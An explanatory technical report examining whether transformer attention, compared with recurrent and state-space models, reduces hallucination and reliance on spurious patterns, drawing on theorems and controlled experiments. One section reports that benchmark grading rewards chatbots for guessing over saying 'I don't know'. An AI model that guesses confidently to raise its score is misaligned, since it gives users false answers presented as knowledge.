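# Whether transformer attention reduces hallucination and reliance on spurious patterns

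## Attention, recurrence and the two kinds of failure

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text. Its central operation is attention, which lets each position in the text draw information directly from other positions, more from some than from others. The transformer appeared in 2017 and displaced the recurrent network, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Some people have since claimed that attention keeps a model closer to the facts because the model can access every earlier word directly, while others have claimed that attention is the reason language models make things up. The same question of whether attention helps or hurts arises for spurious patterns, which are accidental regularities that let a model get right answers for bad reasons.

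### Hallucination, faithfulness and fact

Hallucination here means fluent output that is false or that its source does not support. The term covers two kinds of error, and either can occur without the other. A faithfulness error is output that contradicts the text given to the model or is not supported by it. A factual error is output that is false about the world, whatever the text says. Suppose a user gives a model a passage which states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and asks for the capital according to the passage. Answering "Sydney" would be faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while "Canberra" would be a faithfulness error even though it is the real capital. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) uses the same two cities in a test with planted falsehoods.

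*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses an older pair of labels, intrinsic for hallucinations that contradict the source and extrinsic for those the source can neither confirm nor refute. In its example, the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, since the source never mentions China, though the claim could still be true. Both are faithfulness errors in the sense used here. Sadi and colleagues treat intrinsic/extrinsic and faithfulness/factuality as two names for the same distinction. This is a little hasty, because intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are both identified by comparing the output with a source, and only factuality compares it with the world.

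Attention and recurrence are both token mixers, the model components that move information between positions in a sequence (a token is a word or a piece of one). It is easy to see how a token mixer could cause faithfulness errors, because it determines what the model can recover from the text it is given. How it could cause errors in free recall, where a model answers from its weights with no supporting text, is much less clear.

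### Spurious patterns

A spurious pattern is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that recognises cows in typical pictures but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, and the network had learned to detect grass. Relying on the background can also cause false positives, such as labelling an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from a different source, called out-of-distribution examples. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a network that detects grass can score as well on it as one that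 detects cows.

The standard example for language comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts with "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right merely because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match, but the first sentence no longer implies the second.

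The usual training data contain few examples that would discourage the shortcut. In MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule for negation and still keep the overlap rule.

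Spurious patterns in the data make shortcuts possible, but architecture can affect whether a model takes them. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position. They note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filter everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. This is a toy example, but it makes it reasonable to ask whether attention reduces reliance on spurious patterns.

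### From the LSTM to the transformer

A recurrent network updates a state, a list of numbers of fixed length, once per token:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current token and hₜ₋₁ the state so far. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the classic version. It keeps a memory cell and controls it with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each token. In the now standard form a forget gate f scales down the old contents and an input gate i scales the new candidate content c̃:

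cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

A third gate controls how much of the cell to pass on as output. A forget gate that stays at 1 preserves an entry indefinitely, while one that stays at 0.9 leaves about 12% of it after twenty tokens. The gates don't change the size of the state, which holds as many numbers after fifty words as after five, so each new word must share the same space with the old ones.

Early neural translators ran straight into this limit. An encoder network read the source sentence, and a decoder network wrote the translation from a single vector, in some systems simply the LSTM's last state. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck and gave the decoder a way around it. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network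 scores each hⱼ against the decoder's current state. A softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

This mechanism is attention, and it was added to a recurrent network. Trained on the same English–French data, with sentences of up to 50 words, the plain recurrent model scored 17.82 on BLEU (overlap with human reference translations, out of 100) and the attention model scored 26.75. The plain model's score fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the best attention model's score held up at 50 words and beyond. The comparison is good by the standards of the field, though not perfectly clean. Bahdanau and colleagues also gave the new model a second encoder that read the sentence backwards, so attention may not account for the whole nine-point gain.

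Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then removed the recurrence. In their transformer the tokens of a text attend to one another, which is self-attention. Each token yields three vectors through learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well they match. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and dₖ the length of a key, the whole operation is

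Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

If the last token of a three-token text has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the three tokens, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2. In a real model the values are vectors, and the same weights apply to every entry.

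A model that generates text from left to right masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Because the attention formula does not account for word order, Vaswani and colleagues add a position signal to each token at the start.

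"Attention Is All You Need" replaced recurrence with self-attention, which made training faster and shortened the path between distant words. In a recurrent layer, information from the first of n tokens reaches the last only after about n successive updates, whereas in self-attention it takes one step, however long the text. The paper also notes that taking a weighted average blurs the inputs. One purpose of the parallel heads is to counteract this blurring.

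### State-space models and hybrids

The short path has its price. A transformer that generates text must store keys and values for the entire context, and the work of training grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models go back to a state of fixed size, with an update simple enough to train in parallel:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ

A determines how much of the old state is kept, B how the new token enters, and C how the state produces the output y. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the third output is 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. The first token's weight has fallen to a quarter, and it would fall the same way whatever the token contained. Gu and Dao (2023) fixed this in *Mamba*, the best known state-space model, by computing B, C and the step size that governs A from the current token. Mamba can therefore keep its state through filler or clear it when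 something new begins.

That third output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and so is the output of attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled Mamba's update in this way and obtained an implicit attention matrix for each channel of each layer. They conclude that Mamba's layer is a variant of self-attention. However, Mamba applies no softmax, and its weight on an early token is a product that includes a factor for every token in between, so the intervening text affects how much of the early token survives. The distinction between "attention" and "no attention" is therefore less sharp than the names suggest. Transformers and recurrent models differ more clearly in storage, because a transformer keeps a separate record of each token while a recurrent model keeps one state for all of them.

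Hybrid models combine the two, usually with more recurrent layers than attention layers. Among the models in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Nemotron 3 Nano has self-attention in 15% of its mixing layers and Kimi Linear in 25%. Granite-4.0-H, one of four hybrids in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), has full attention in only four layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) uses "linear attention" for all mixers with a fixed state, including Mamba, but this report calls those mixers recurrent.

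### Why attention might help, and why it might hurt

The argument that attention helps is based on how it stores context. Attention "explicitly does not compress context at all" (Gu and Dao), whereas a recurrent model is limited by how well it compresses context. A model that has to restate a source should do better if it can still access the full text.

An English sentence in Bahdanau and colleagues' test set defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The translator without attention translated the beginning well, but then made the right depend on the doctor's state of health. The error is purely one of faithfulness, because the French is good but its meaning differs from the source. The version with attention translated the sentence correctly. Bahdanau and colleagues chose this example to make their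 point, but it is consistent with the decline they measured on long sentences.

The case for harm starts from the fact that attention weights content by how well queries match keys, without testing whether the content is true. Sadi and colleagues call this "associative retrieval without a validity check". *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), for example, tested how language models label a new item after seeing worked examples with wrong labels. It found a small number of heads, which it calls false induction heads, that attended to the wrong labels of similar earlier examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Disabling these heads made the models follow the false examples less.

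Other papers propose different causes within the mechanism. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) hypothesizes that some hallucinations about supplied text occur because the model occasionally fails to retrieve exactly the right item. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) suggests that hallucinations may stem from difficulty composing functions, such as combining two separate facts to find the birthday of someone's father.

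*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, credits attention with long-range access but also lists it as a source of error, because its weights may spread thin over long inputs. If a hundred tokens with a score of 0 are added to the example above, the weight on the best match drops from 0.67 to 0.07. But a trained model can also produce larger scores, and raising the best match's score from 2 to 7 brings its weight back up to 0.91. Dilution is therefore a risk of the formula, but whether it happens in a given model has to be measured.

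Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) go much further in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, arguing that hallucination is a structural outcome of the transformer. They suggest that a model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may give a fluent answer, because the two names appear together in texts about astronomy. They grant that current models are less likely to make this particular mistake. InfoQ's *The State Space Solution to Hallucinations* makes a similar argument for a general audience, claiming that transformers hallucinate because of their architecture and that state-space models would hallucinate less. The article reports no test comparing the two kinds of model trained on the same data, and it concedes that transformers are better at copying long passages and recalling exact details.

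The broad version of the argument also applies to recurrent models, since neither the state-space update nor the LSTM's contains a check of truth. Ackermann and Emanuilov name four mechanisms behind the problem: generation one token at a time, self-attention, a training objective that rewards likely text, and fine-tuning that rewards an answer over a refusal. A chatbot built on Mamba could share all but self-attention. An argument against attention in particular has to rest on something that attention does and recurrence does not.

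One candidate is the same property that supports the case for help. If attention keeps the text more fully available, a model with attention should follow that text more closely, whether the text is right or wrong. The two claims are then compatible, because more attention would mean fewer faithfulness errors but more factual errors whenever the text contains a falsehood. The model that answers "Sydney" is being faithful to its text. Neither argument gives much reason to expect a difference in free recall.

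Expectations about spurious patterns are vaguer. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that models that ignore word order would rely on word overlap, while recurrent models, which process words in sequence, might instead treat any unbroken stretch of a sentence as implied by the whole. Self-attention can relate any word to any other, which should make overlap easy to detect and word order no harder to use, so it could either increase or reduce reliance on overlap.

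### Why the question is hard to test

Many studies compare transformers with the models they replaced. Most of these comparisons cannot establish whether attention reduces hallucination or reliance on spurious patterns, for several reasons that tend to occur together.

Many of the older models already had attention. Vaswani and colleagues say in their abstract that the best translation models of the time used it to connect the encoder and decoder. Comparing such a model with a transformer tests the effect of replacing recurrence with self-attention, but gives little evidence about the effect of having attention at all. The inference models in McCoy and colleagues are also hard to separate by whether they use attention, because even the baseline with no access to word order, the Decomposable Attention model, relies on it to align the two sentences.

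Pretraining, in which a model learns from general text before it is trained on its task, arrived at about the same time. BERT, the transformer, was the only pretrained model of the four in that comparison. If BERT resists a spurious pattern better than an LSTM does, the reason could be self-attention or pretraining, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Data and vocabulary changed as well. Bahdanau and colleagues reached 28.45 BLEU on the 2014 English–French news test with their longest training run, and Vaswani and colleagues reached 41.8 on the same test three years later. The earlier system learned from a selection of 348 million words, the later one from 36 million sentence pairs. The earlier system also had a vocabulary of 30,000 whole words per language and a single placeholder for all other words, while the transformer built rare words out of pieces. On sentences without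 unknown words, and when it was not allowed to output the placeholder, the 2014 model scored 36.15. Those sentences are different and probably easier, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of the gap has nothing to do with how tokens exchange information.

Size is tangled up in the same results. The smaller transformer of Vaswani and colleagues scored 38.1 on English–French, below an existing convolutional system at 40.46 and Google's recurrent one at 39.92. Only the larger transformer, with three times as many training steps, beat them. (The smaller one had used far less computation than either rival, which is a real advantage, but a different one.)

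The problem persists with newer models. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that comparable hybrids were trained on very different amounts of text. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* pairs four hybrids with their closest non-hybrid relatives and acknowledges that no pair allows a perfect comparison. In three of the four pairs, the hybrid came out later, so it also reflects whatever else its developers had learned in the meantime.

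Answering the question requires comparing models that have different token mixers but match as closely as possible in training data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and size. A few such comparisons exist. Sadi and colleagues use Pythia, a family of transformers, and Mamba models trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer. The sizes match only roughly, with 1 billion parameters against 790 million in one pair, and the training settings differ. Other parts of the network also differ, since Mamba's block contains a short convolution and a gate and has no separate feed-forward layer. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares the transformer Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid, a closer match in training. But Olmo Hybrid still has attention layers, so this comparison can show what recurrence adds but not what a model loses without attention.

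## What mathematical proofs say about architecture and error

Proofs are useful here because matched comparisons are scarce. A theorem applies to every model that meets its assumptions, so using it does not require training a transformer and a Mamba on the same text. But some of these assumptions are far from true of any model people use, and the best-known proofs about hallucination have nothing to do with attention.

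### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that can't be worked out from any rule. One of their examples is the statement that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't infer this if it never saw it in training, and almost every other statement of the same form is false.

Their bound rests on an old estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the n facts in a corpus are random draws from a large pool, in which some facts are much commoner than others. The chance that the next draw will be a fact missing from the corpus is close to the share of the n draws that came up exactly once. A model that predicts text well has to allow for such new facts, because real text keeps bringing them. But it has no way to tell which of the unseen statements are true,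 and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so most of the probability it sets aside for new facts lands on falsehoods. Hence

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − correction terms

In a calibrated model, the statements generated with any given probability make up about the same share of the model's output as of real text. Miscalibration is the departure from this. The correction terms are small if the corpus is large and false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones.

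Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions, with a corpus without falsehoods, a world that doesn't change, and no prompt. The error remains even under these conditions, and they describe it as "having nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture".

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in training, such as the titles of published articles, or about systematic facts like arithmetic, and they suggest that a different architecture might help with those. They also see no statistical reason for a model to be unfaithful to a source it is given, since a system could check its output against the source and discard the failures. So the bound applies to factual errors in free recall and doesn't cover faithfulness errors, which a token mixer affects most directly.

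The bound also requires two regularity assumptions. Roughly, no unseen statement may be much likelier than the others to be true, and none may be much likelier to appear. *Innovation* (2026) shows that with only the first assumption, the bound weakens as the corpus grows and becomes vacuous once the number of documents passes roughly |U|/K, where U is the set of unseen statements and K is a parameter for the sparsity of facts. Adding the second assumption removes this dependence on corpus size.

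### From generating statements to sorting them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". Their device is to use the language model as a classifier. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then, for any language model,

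err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_c is the classifier's error rate, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the accepted statements.

The inequality comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. Twice its error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid text rejected is within δ of the probability that the model generates text the classifier rejects. That text is either an error, which counts towards err, or a valid statement. Each rejected valid statement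 has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these terms gives the bound, and no step depends on how the model computes its probabilities.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday but always answers birthday questions with a date. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It misclassifies all the valid examples, which make up half the total, so err_c is 1/2. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

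Suppose a training corpus contains 100,000 birthday statements, and 20,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% share the singleton rate. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. A model that always answers with a date gets 364 in 365 of those wrong, or 19.9% of all questions. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that a model just out of pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays in such a case.

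The rule concerns errors about people whom the corpus leaves out. A model could memorise the birthdays of the 20,000 people who appear once, and their number serves only to estimate how often questions about the omitted people will come up. The singleton rate is a share of statements rather than people. If the 100,000 were people instead of statements, and the other 80,000 each appeared five times, the corpus would hold 420,000 statements and the singleton rate would be 4.8%.

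The proven guarantee is weaker than the rule of thumb. It holds with a probability of at least 99%, and it subtracts 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the singleton rate, where N is the number of statements. At N = 100,000 the last term is 0.33, which is larger than the singleton rate of 0.20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 10 million statements and the same singleton rate, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 15% for a calibrated model.

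Almost everything then depends on δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the training loss, so training should correct the error. Later training doesn't necessarily keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

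A model that replied "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person in the birthday example would make no errors. Its δ would be 0.2, because it would abstain on 20% of questions where the training text gives a date. Abstention is therefore a complete escape from the bound, and Kalai and colleagues say plainly that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had pretraining and nothing else. More layers don't help, and neither does chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. No amount of computation recovers a birthday that the training text doesn't contain. The bound favours no architecture. (Measured error on long-tail facts is a different matter, since a model can also fail to retain what it did read.)

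Architecture can still affect err_c, because if no model in a family can represent some distinction, the classifier will be poor for all of them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model predicts from "out of" in both cases, so at least half of its completions are wrong. Attention and recurrence can both retain "She" over so short a sentence, so the example doesn't show a difference between them. A proof that attention does worse than recurrence would need the same form, using a distinction that recurrence can represent and attention can't.

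### Grading that rewards guessing

Models can avoid errors by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. The paper proves that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and acknowledges that the proof is trivial. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way, and the exception, WildBench, allows partial credit.

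Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

The argument establishes what would maximise a score. Whether the pursuit of benchmark scores keeps released models guessing is an empirical question, and the paper supports its answer with the survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment. Still, the incentive to guess is real, and it is the same for a transformer and a recurrent model. Access to a search engine doesn't remove it, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

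Comparing architectures by accuracy alone can hide differences in how often they give false answers. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, while another gets 55 right and abstains on 45. The first scores higher on accuracy, even though the second gave no false answers.

### A proof about every computable model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use Cantor's diagonal argument to prove that no computable language model can be free of hallucination. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answers by a function f whose value at s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, whose value at s₁ differs from h₁'s answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input. A variation on the construction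 makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

The theorem covers transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, so it isn't evidence for choosing one over another. It still applies with added depth or chain of thought, because a deeper model or a model with a longer prompt is still a computable function. A model can avoid error by declining every question outside its training data, but if it answers even one, some ground-truth function f makes that answer wrong. Xu and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to models that consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

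The main objection is that this definition of hallucination is so broad that it includes any disagreement with a computable function on any input. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet. The list has 2ⁿ entries, which would take existing models too long to write out when n is large. Few people would call that failure a hallucination. The function f is also artificial. The proof constructs it solely to contradict the models, and nothing connects it to the questions that people ask. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach, and those include nearly all the errors that users complain about.

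Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. A model that failed on every input longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly anyone would notice. In the same setting as Xu and colleagues, they prove that, with enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. This theorem is compatible with Xu and colleagues' but offers little practical reassurance. Its proof assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the true answers, so the training data required could far exceed any real corpus.

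### The influence of a single symbol

Attention is diluted in long texts because its weights are shared among more tokens. A larger score can offset this, but a trained model's fixed parameters limit how large its scores can be. Hahn (2019) showed in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that if no score is larger than A in absolute value, the weight on any one of n tokens is at most e²ᴬ/(n − 1), which goes to zero as the text grows.

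Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 higher than every other token's. Its attention weight is then e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), where n is the number of tokens and e⁵ is about 148. With 100 tokens, the weight is 148/(148 + 99), or 0.60. With 10,000 tokens, it is 148/(148 + 9,999), or 0.015.

| Tokens in the text | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
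| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.9 |

The necessary lead, shown in the last column, grows by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, so a model can learn scores that suit quite long texts. But no fixed lead is enough for every length.

Hahn followed the effect through all the layers of a transformer. If one symbol other than the last changes, the final output vector changes by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the string. This makes long inputs hard to classify when changing any one symbol changes the answer. The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. As strings get longer, a transformer's predictions on PARITY approach chance. A recurrent network can do the task at any length by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. Stacked negations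 present the same difficulty as PARITY, because each additional "it is not the case that" reverses the truth of the whole sentence.

Here the theory does favour recurrence, at least for networks like the LSTM. But the theorem covers what a recurrent network can do, and a trained one may behave differently. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 shrinks an early symbol's influence much faster than 1/n. Hahn also studies formal languages, so any link to hallucination is an inference. One might infer, for example, that if a single "not" in a long contract barely changes the output, a summary may get the clause backwards. Hahn cautions that the results are asymptotic and needn't be conclusive for real systems. For any maximum length, some transformer gets every string right. Experiments are needed to measure how sensitive trained models are to single symbols.

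*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that recognises PARITY with perfect accuracy. This is consistent with Hahn's result for ordinary softmax attention, which limits confidence and not accuracy, because the difference between two outputs can shrink towards zero while the model still gives the correct answer. Adding layer normalisation, a step in standard transformers that rescales each vector and can magnify small differences, brought the model's confidence arbitrarily close to perfect. Chiang and Cholak also found that transformers could fail to generalise to longer strings on the simple task of checking whether a string starts with a 1, where the model has to focus on one position. A simple remedy helped, and it also improved machine translation on sentences of unfamiliar length.

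Adding a fixed number of layers doesn't overcome Hahn's bound, because the layers, heads or parameters would have to keep growing with the length of the text. Chain of thought does overcome it. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough for every regular language, including PARITY. The model can write down the running result after each symbol, so its output serves as a recurrent state. Abstaining would avoid a false answer, but only if the model could detect that it had lost track of the symbol, which Hahn's theorem doesn't address.

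### Composing two facts in one layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* is the most direct attempt to trace hallucination to attention. Its test case is a prompt that names the mothers of n people, gives the professions of n people, and then asks for the profession of John's mother.

The proof uses three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer a question such as what John's mother does for a living. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so her message has to let him look up anybody's. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ ways to assign the professions, and a message that distinguishes them all takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, at least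 two assignments produce the same message, and for some questions Xavier can't know the answer.

An attention layer is in Xavier's position. Its output at the token "John" is a weighted average, which is one sum over the tokens divided by another. Faye's sentences contribute to each head a vector of d numbers for the upper sum and a single number for the lower one. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits. The layer therefore can't be reliable if

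H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

and the probability of a wrong answer, over random assignments and questions, is then at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the difference between the two sides.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. With 10,000 people, the right side is about 132,900, so R is about 66,800 and the layer must fail on at least 17% of questions. But that prompt contains 20,000 sentences, and with fewer than about 5,300 people the theorem does not show that the layer must make any errors.

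The limit comes from having to do two steps in one layer. The paper notes that this affects even a plain lookup. After a list of birthplaces, the question "where was Einstein born?" is too hard for one layer if the answer has to appear at the last token, because that token can't first collect the name "Einstein" and then search for it. A second layer can do the search, and the paper notes that its proof breaks down for multiple layers. It also reports anecdotes of language models failing to compose facts, but the theorem can't explain those failures because the models have many layers and the domains are much too small.

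Chain of thought also helps, because a model can write "John's mother is Helen" and continue from there. The paper proves that the number of written steps needed for long cascades of functions grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)). With the constant in the proof and the layer described above, however, this minimum stays below one step until n passes 650 million. Abstaining would avoid the hallucination but leave the question unanswered.

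For models with many layers, the paper's argument relies on a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about computer memory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers needs very little working memory, so if the conjecture holds, then for long enough prompts it can't reliably decide whether a chain of permitted steps leads from given premises to a conclusion. The same reasoning should apply to a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, because it also needs very little memory.

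*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) removes the need for a conjecture. It proves that a text-generating transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. In the example above Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so even with one layer the prompt would need 2²⁵⁶ tokens for the theorem to apply. The result is a real mathematical advance, but it has no bearing on any prompt a person could write. The paper also shows that a small model with one more layer can do the task, as can a small one-layer model with chain of thought.

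*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the argument about Faye, Grace and Xavier to a single state-space layer and finds that it, too, must be wide to compose functions over large domains. A state-space model's fixed-size state also limits how long a text it can copy exactly. Transformers' difficulty with composition is therefore a poor reason to expect fewer hallucinations from a state-space model such as Mamba.

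## Small controlled tasks that isolate the architecture

The theorems don't establish what trained models do with texts of ordinary length. One way to test this is to invent a simple task, generate as many examples as necessary, and train each architecture on them from random starting weights. The models are trained on nothing else, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them. The experimenter also knows the rule that generates the examples, so every error is easy to identify.

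### Remembering one bit

The simplest of these tasks comes from *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. A flip-flop string alternates instructions with bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i marks the next bit as irrelevant, and r reads the memory, so the bit after r must equal the bit after the most recent w. For example, "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is valid, but "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is not, because the last write stored a 1. The model has to supply the bit after each r. A wrong bit contradicts the model's input, which makes it a simple form of faithfulness error.

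Both architectures can represent the solution. An LSTM can hold the bit in its memory cell and overwrite it only after a w. A two-layer transformer can find the most recent w and copy its bit. The experiment therefore tests what models learn rather than what they can express, which is the subject of most of the proofs.

Each training string was 512 symbols long, or 256 instructions, and 80% of the instructions were ignores. The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and was trained on 160,000 strings. It was compared with a one-layer LSTM that had 133,000 parameters and trained for a twentieth as many steps. On new strings of the same kind, almost all the transformers made no errors. The harder tests used mixtures of instructions that are possible but very rare in the training data.

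| Strings | Ignore | Write | Read | Reads in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 1% | 1% | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 45% | 45% | 345,781 |

In the sparse strings, a model often has to remember a bit for a hundred instructions or more. The probability of 100 instructions in a row without a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰ in the training data, or about 1 in 38,000, so all of training probably included fewer than a hundred reads at that distance. In the dense strings, the relevant write is usually one or two instructions back, but other writes surround it.

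The transformers made sporadic errors, which the paper calls attention glitches, on both kinds of string. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, and it rose and fell within a single run even after performance on ordinary strings had settled. The LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs.

Dilution of attention over a long text can explain some of the errors on sparse strings, but it poorly explains those on dense strings, where the right answer is close by. In dense strings, the model has to rank the latest write above the one just before it, and the two may differ only in position. The paper analyses a one-layer model whose attention always selects a single token, which rules out dilution, and shows that the model can still select the wrong token unless its weights satisfy an exact condition.

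Adding a term to the training loss that rewards concentrated attention reduced the errors by about a factor of ten, but some of the models trained this way concentrated their attention on the wrong write. Making the transformer larger had no consistent effect. More training on ordinary strings improved the results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones. Across more than 10,000 transformers, no change to the architecture or the training method eliminated the errors on both kinds of string.

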